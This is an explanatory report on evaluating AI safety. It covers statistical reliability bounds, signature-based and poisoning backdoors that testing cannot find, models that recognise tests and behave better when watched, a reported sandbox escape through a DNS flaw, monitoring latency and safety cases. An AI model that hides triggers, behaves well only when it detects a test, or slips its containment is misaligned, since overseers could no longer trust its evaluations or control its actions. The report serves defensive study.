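The zero-failure bound requires about 30,000 tests for the same limit, although its 95% confidence has a different meaning. Strong earlier evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed, but much of the final confidence then comes from that evidence. The earlier confidence must also be about a failure rate lower than the one claimed. If the assessor is 80% confident only that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then ε equals *b* and the formula gives 80% no matter how many tests succeed.

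Researchers have extended the method to some of the problems that AI testers face. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for one failure making the next more or less likely. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes that when a self-driving car moves to a new setting, part of the evidence from the earlier one should count, rather than all or none of it. Even with the method, road testing cannot demonstrate the desired reliability in some cases, according to work cited in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026).

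For the office assistant, the obvious source of earlier evidence is the record of its previous version. That record would justify strong confidence only if the company had good reason to believe the new version is no worse. This is hard to assume after a training update, because in the ConflictEval results the same pair of updates helped some models and harmed others. The company would also have to know how many failures the previous version had. If users rarely report harmful answers and nobody samples the logs, a year without a reported failure could include many that no one noticed.

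## Judging what a passed test does not cover

Suppose the office assistant refuses all 5,000 of the company's harmful tasks. A programmer could write a second assistant that refuses only the tasks on a list of those 5,000 and carries out everything else, including other harmful tasks. It would pass the same test. A programmer could do this for any finite test, so passed tests can never by themselves rule out a failure on an untested input.

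Nobody would build the second assistant by accident, but a model could well refuse harmful requests except in some rare circumstance, such as when a request contains a particular sequence of six words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, testing every such sequence at a billion per second would take about 32 million years.

### Assumptions that allow a wider conclusion

To conclude anything about untested inputs, testers must assume something about the inputs or the system. The bounds in the last section assume that the test inputs are a random sample of those the system will receive. They apply only to the overall failure rate, so a system can meet a very low bound and still fail every time on one particular request.

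Testers might also assume that the system treats similar inputs alike, and so take one refusal as evidence that it would refuse other wordings of the same request. This assumption is risky with language models. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can greatly raise the chance of a harmful answer.

Knowing how a component works can justify a much broader conclusion than tests alone. The assistant's permission rule compares the recipient of a message with a list of approved contacts. It makes the same comparison whatever the message contains, so a few tests and a reading of the code cover every possible message. Nobody can yet read a classifier's weights well enough to draw a similar conclusion about it.

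Even a random sample may be misleading about attacks if whoever supplied the system wanted it to pass the test and fail later.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor. Using a secret key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the loan amount.

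One way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether small details of each input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the same answer as the original classifier. To find an input on which the two classifiers differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing will find such an input, and even someone who has seen several of them can't make a new one.

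Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which holds even when the tester can inspect the model. The attacker trains the model with the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

| | First result | Stronger result |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester can examine | Inputs and answers | The weights and training data as well |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer |
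| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Mathematical assumption | Nobody can forge the signatures | Certain problems in cryptography and statistics are too hard to solve |

Both results assume a tester with realistic computing power. Neither is evidence that an honest developer's model contains a backdoor, and the stronger result has not been proved for language models. But the first rules out any general method of certifying, from inputs and answers alone, that a model has no hidden trigger. It also limits what testers can claim about resistance to manipulated inputs, because a backdoored classifier can look identical to a perfectly resistant one even though every input has a slightly altered version that it misclassifies.

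The bank has some partial remedies. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm. Producing this proof takes far more work than the training, and the method helps much less if the bank also relies on the company to design the algorithm. Training the classifier further may not help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each application can disrupt the trigger, but only if the bank knows roughly how much the attacker will change, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it.

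*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that one common way of planting a backdoor cannot achieve this secrecy. In that method, the attacker adds training examples whose labels teach the model to react to a trigger. If the model can learn the trigger from those examples, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn it too. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be impossible to get before an attack. The result also does not apply to attackers who can alter the weights or the random numbers directly.

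A company that trains its own input classifier is therefore in a better position than one that buys a finished classifier. If the office assistant uses a purchased classifier, the company can test the system with that classifier rating everything as harmless, as it did in its earlier test of silent failure. If the other mechanisms still keep attacks within the limit, they provide some protection against a hidden trigger that nobody has found. If the same supplier provides two mechanisms, the company should also test the system with both disabled.

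### Attackers who keep trying

An attack success rate is an average over the attempts in a test, but attackers don't choose their attempts at random. If the rate is 0.2% and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 1,000 times has an 86% chance.

The same average could also mean that two requests in every thousand always succeed and the rest never do. Repeating a refused request would then be pointless, but an attacker who found a request that succeeds could use it every time and share it with others.

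Testers can partly make up for what a passed test does not cover by attacking the complete system repeatedly and reporting how much effort it resisted. For example, a report might state that four experienced testers made 20,000 attempts in 40 hours, knew which mechanism had blocked each one, and never obtained a harmful action. This is much more informative than a claim that the system is secure, but it doesn't show what the same testers could do in 400 hours.

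The stated budget has to include the attack method. For example, Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model worked well against one automated search but hardly at all against a much smaller one. Testers also need to run a new search after each fix, because repeating the old attacks shows only that the fix stops those attacks.

OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models as attackers, which continuously try to reach the internet from their isolated environment, break through security boundaries, or contact agents they should not be able to reach. Such testing can still miss a gap. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the company had introduced tighter network restrictions and continuous security testing. But on 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the DNS settings, which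 control how computers look up internet addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested, perhaps because the names look invented or the opportunity to misbehave is too convenient. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in use.

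Safety training can make this problem worse. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model recognised tests more often as an experimental training run progressed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), they also found that adding thoughts about being tested to the model's chain of thought, or removing them, changed how often it took covert actions.

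This can distort a comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and 10% of those it doesn't, and that safety training leaves both rates unchanged but raises the share it recognises from 10% to 60%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tests recognised | 10% | 60% |
| Misbehaviour in recognised tests | 2% | 2% |
| Misbehaviour in other tests | 10% | 10% |
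| Misbehaviour in all tests | 9.2% | 5.2% |

The training appears to have prevented almost half of the misbehaviour. In real use, where the model has no test to recognise, it might still misbehave 10% of the time. A two-by-two experiment on safety training and a filter would have the same problem, because the training would change how the model responds to the test as well as to the filter.

Models can often recognise tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes earlier work by Needham and colleagues, who used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to measure how well nine leading models could tell tests from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

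*EvalDetectBench*, published in September 2026, measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it would consider this unprompted. The paper found that scores depend on how testers ask the question and which model wrote the transcripts. A set of questions that works well for one model may work badly for another.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but this isn't evidence that they fail to recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reported that all the models it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity. It also notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results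 to be reliable.

The evidence on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which models that mentioned a test often behaved more safely, and other work in which adding or removing such mentions had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. In a third study, researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. A developer therefore has to measure the effect on its own model.

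One method is to change the model's internal activity so that it treats the test as real use. Researchers tried this on a model they had trained to add optional notes called type hints to its computer code during tests but not in real use. The change reduced the number of hints. This is a useful check of the method because the researchers knew how the model should behave in each setting. Testers usually don't know this about the models they assess, and the change might also affect other behaviour.

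Testers should measure whether the model recognises tests in every configuration they compare, and build some tests from real tasks. OpenAI's proposed training guidelines go further by asking developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But if developers respond to a high score by training the model not to mention tests, the score will fall even if the model still recognises them.

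### Releasing the system in stages

Users who don't intend to attack the system may also send inputs unlike those in the test. A customer of the office assistant might upload scanned contracts, write in a language the company never tested, or leave the assistant working for a whole day. Each could expose a failure that a random sample of last year's requests would miss.

Staged release limits how many people such a failure can affect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions. It then restored limited access.

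The company later described a sequence of research in isolated environments, then use by employees, then release to customers. The system must pass a safety review before each new stage. The protections also change, relying more on isolation during research and more on the model's own training after release. Evidence from one stage therefore comes from a different configuration than the one used in the next.

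A developer should decide in advance what would stop a release, because once customers depend on a product, it is tempting to excuse each new failure. Suppose the company behind the office assistant accepts at most 1 harmful action in 10,000 sessions and plans a first stage of 20,000 sessions. It might stop the release as soon as it confirms a sixth harmful action. The chance of stopping is less than 2% if the true rate is at the limit, and 93% if it is five times the limit.

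These figures assume that the company finds every harmful action. If its monitor detects only half of them, the chance of stopping at five times the limit falls to 38%. The company could have people review a random sample of sessions in which no mechanism raised an alarm, to estimate how many harmful actions it is missing. It might also decide that one very serious failure, such as sending a customer's files to a stranger, is enough to stop the release.

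OpenAI's internal rules show how long such a stop can take. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. A control in OpenAI's computing infrastructure can stop further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. If both 30-minute steps take their full time, the model could run for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, almost all of it before anyone gives the order to stop.

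OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines also recommend pausing training automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This makes human oversight fail closed, like the office assistant's rule that blocks an action when no reviewer is available.

### Changes that require retesting

A passed test applies only to the configuration the testers ran. The company should therefore decide before release which changes will invalidate the result and which tests the changed system would then need to pass. The table gives a possible plan for the office assistant.

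| Change | Tests to run again |
|---|---|
| The company trains the model further | Every risk in the complete system, each mechanism removed in turn, and the activation probe's accuracy |
| The company switches to another model | The covering array and the tests of the complete system |
| Someone edits the system prompt | Attack success, false refusals, and the accuracy of any monitor that reads the model's reasoning |
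| The company changes a classifier's threshold | Joint misses, calculated from recorded scores, then a test of the complete system |
| A supplier updates a classifier or judge | Its verdicts on the shared inputs, its overlap with other checks, and the complete system |
| The assistant gets a new tool or wider permissions | New harmful tasks that use the tool, including tests with the action judge or human review unavailable |
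| The company changes the order of checks or a time-out rule | The affected sequences and every way each check can fail |
| Reviewers get more work or new instructions | A sample of harmful and harmless actions sent to them during normal work |
| The company enters a new market or language | New random samples from those users, with updated weights |
| Someone finds a new kind of attack | A new search against the complete system |

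The company also needs to know when a change has happened. If a supplier can update or replace a component without notice, the company should record which version answered each call, as Yang did, and regularly repeat a small set of tests.

The company's specification allows a new mechanism to raise the attack success rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Ten updates could each stay within this allowance when compared with the previous version, but together raise the rate by 2 points, past the 1% limit for the whole system. The company therefore needs to test the current system against the fixed limit as well as against the previous version.

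Some of the affected components may be hard to find. OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track where else they have used a model that turns out to be misaligned, for example to produce training data or grade answers. If the office assistant's action judge also graded the company's tests, a fault in the judge would cast doubt on both the product and its test results.

### Evidence that does not depend on more inputs

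Access to a model's weights and internal activity can reveal things that its answers don't. Testers can look for signs that the model recognises a test, or check whether an update changed its response to harmful requests. But this evidence is hard to turn into a guarantee. In the ConflictEval experiments, changes in internal activity poorly predicted how much protection a model lost. Goldwasser and colleagues' stronger result shows that even full access can fail to reveal a backdoor in some models.

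Formal proof works best on small components with clear rules. Suppose the company wants to ensure that no action runs after the action judge times out unless a person approves it. The judge can allow, block, escalate or time out. The reviewer can approve, reject, fail to answer or be absent, and the action can be a deletion, an outside message or something else. A program can check all 48 combinations in an instant.

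The result would hold whatever the model wrote, because the rule does not depend on the model's text. But the proof assumes that the software follows the rule as written, and it does not show that the reviewer will make good decisions. Anthropic considers it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, so proofs of this kind can support only part of the claim.

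Physical limits and permissions can also protect against failures that nobody anticipated. For example, if the office assistant has no ability to send payments, an attacker who gets past every classifier still can't make it send one. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It restricts what they can do inside a sandbox, separates them from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole group of machines off from the internet. The DNS flaw shows that such limits depend on correct settings, so testers have to check the barrier itself. They also need to consider indirect routes, such as the assistant getting an approved contact to make a payment.

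### Safety cases and the evidence they need

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a written argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests four kinds of argument for advanced AI. A developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe.

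The safety case for the office assistant could begin with the claim that attacks succeed at most 1% of the time. The company would support this claim with tests of the complete system, state which kinds of attack and which attack budgets the tests covered, and explain how it would detect a change after release. Separate results for each mechanism would not be enough, because they don't show how many attacks get past all the mechanisms.

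According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI regards full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models can develop unexpected behaviour at each new level of capability. The guidelines cover training runs but not deployment.

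| Safeguard | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Check the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, track recognition of tests, and hide the model's reasoning from automated graders |
| Containment | Use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox and its infrastructure, and test every service the model could reach |
| Monitoring | Detect harmful actions as they happen, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically before harm occurs |

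The guidelines also give several senior managers the power to veto a run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Records of such attempts would help with testing combinations of safeguards, because they could show how often only one layer prevented harm.

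In December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the models, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

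None of these accounts describes a requirement to measure how training, containment and monitoring affect one another. Two of the September recommendations do address possible interactions. Hiding the model's reasoning from graders should prevent training from making that reasoning less useful to a monitor, but this is a precaution and doesn't measure the effect. Using versions of the model from training to attack the sandbox shows whether containment holds against the model's current abilities, but not whether the monitor would notice an escape.

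OpenAI wrote in November that it evaluates at each stage whether the "combined protections are sufficient". To support that judgement, a developer could plant a harmless gap in the sandbox and give the same tasks to several versions of the model from different points in training. The developer would record how often each version used the gap and how often the monitor raised an alarm in time. If later versions used the gap less often but the monitor missed a larger share of the remaining cases, the developer would have found an interaction that separate tests of the model and the sandbox could not reveal.
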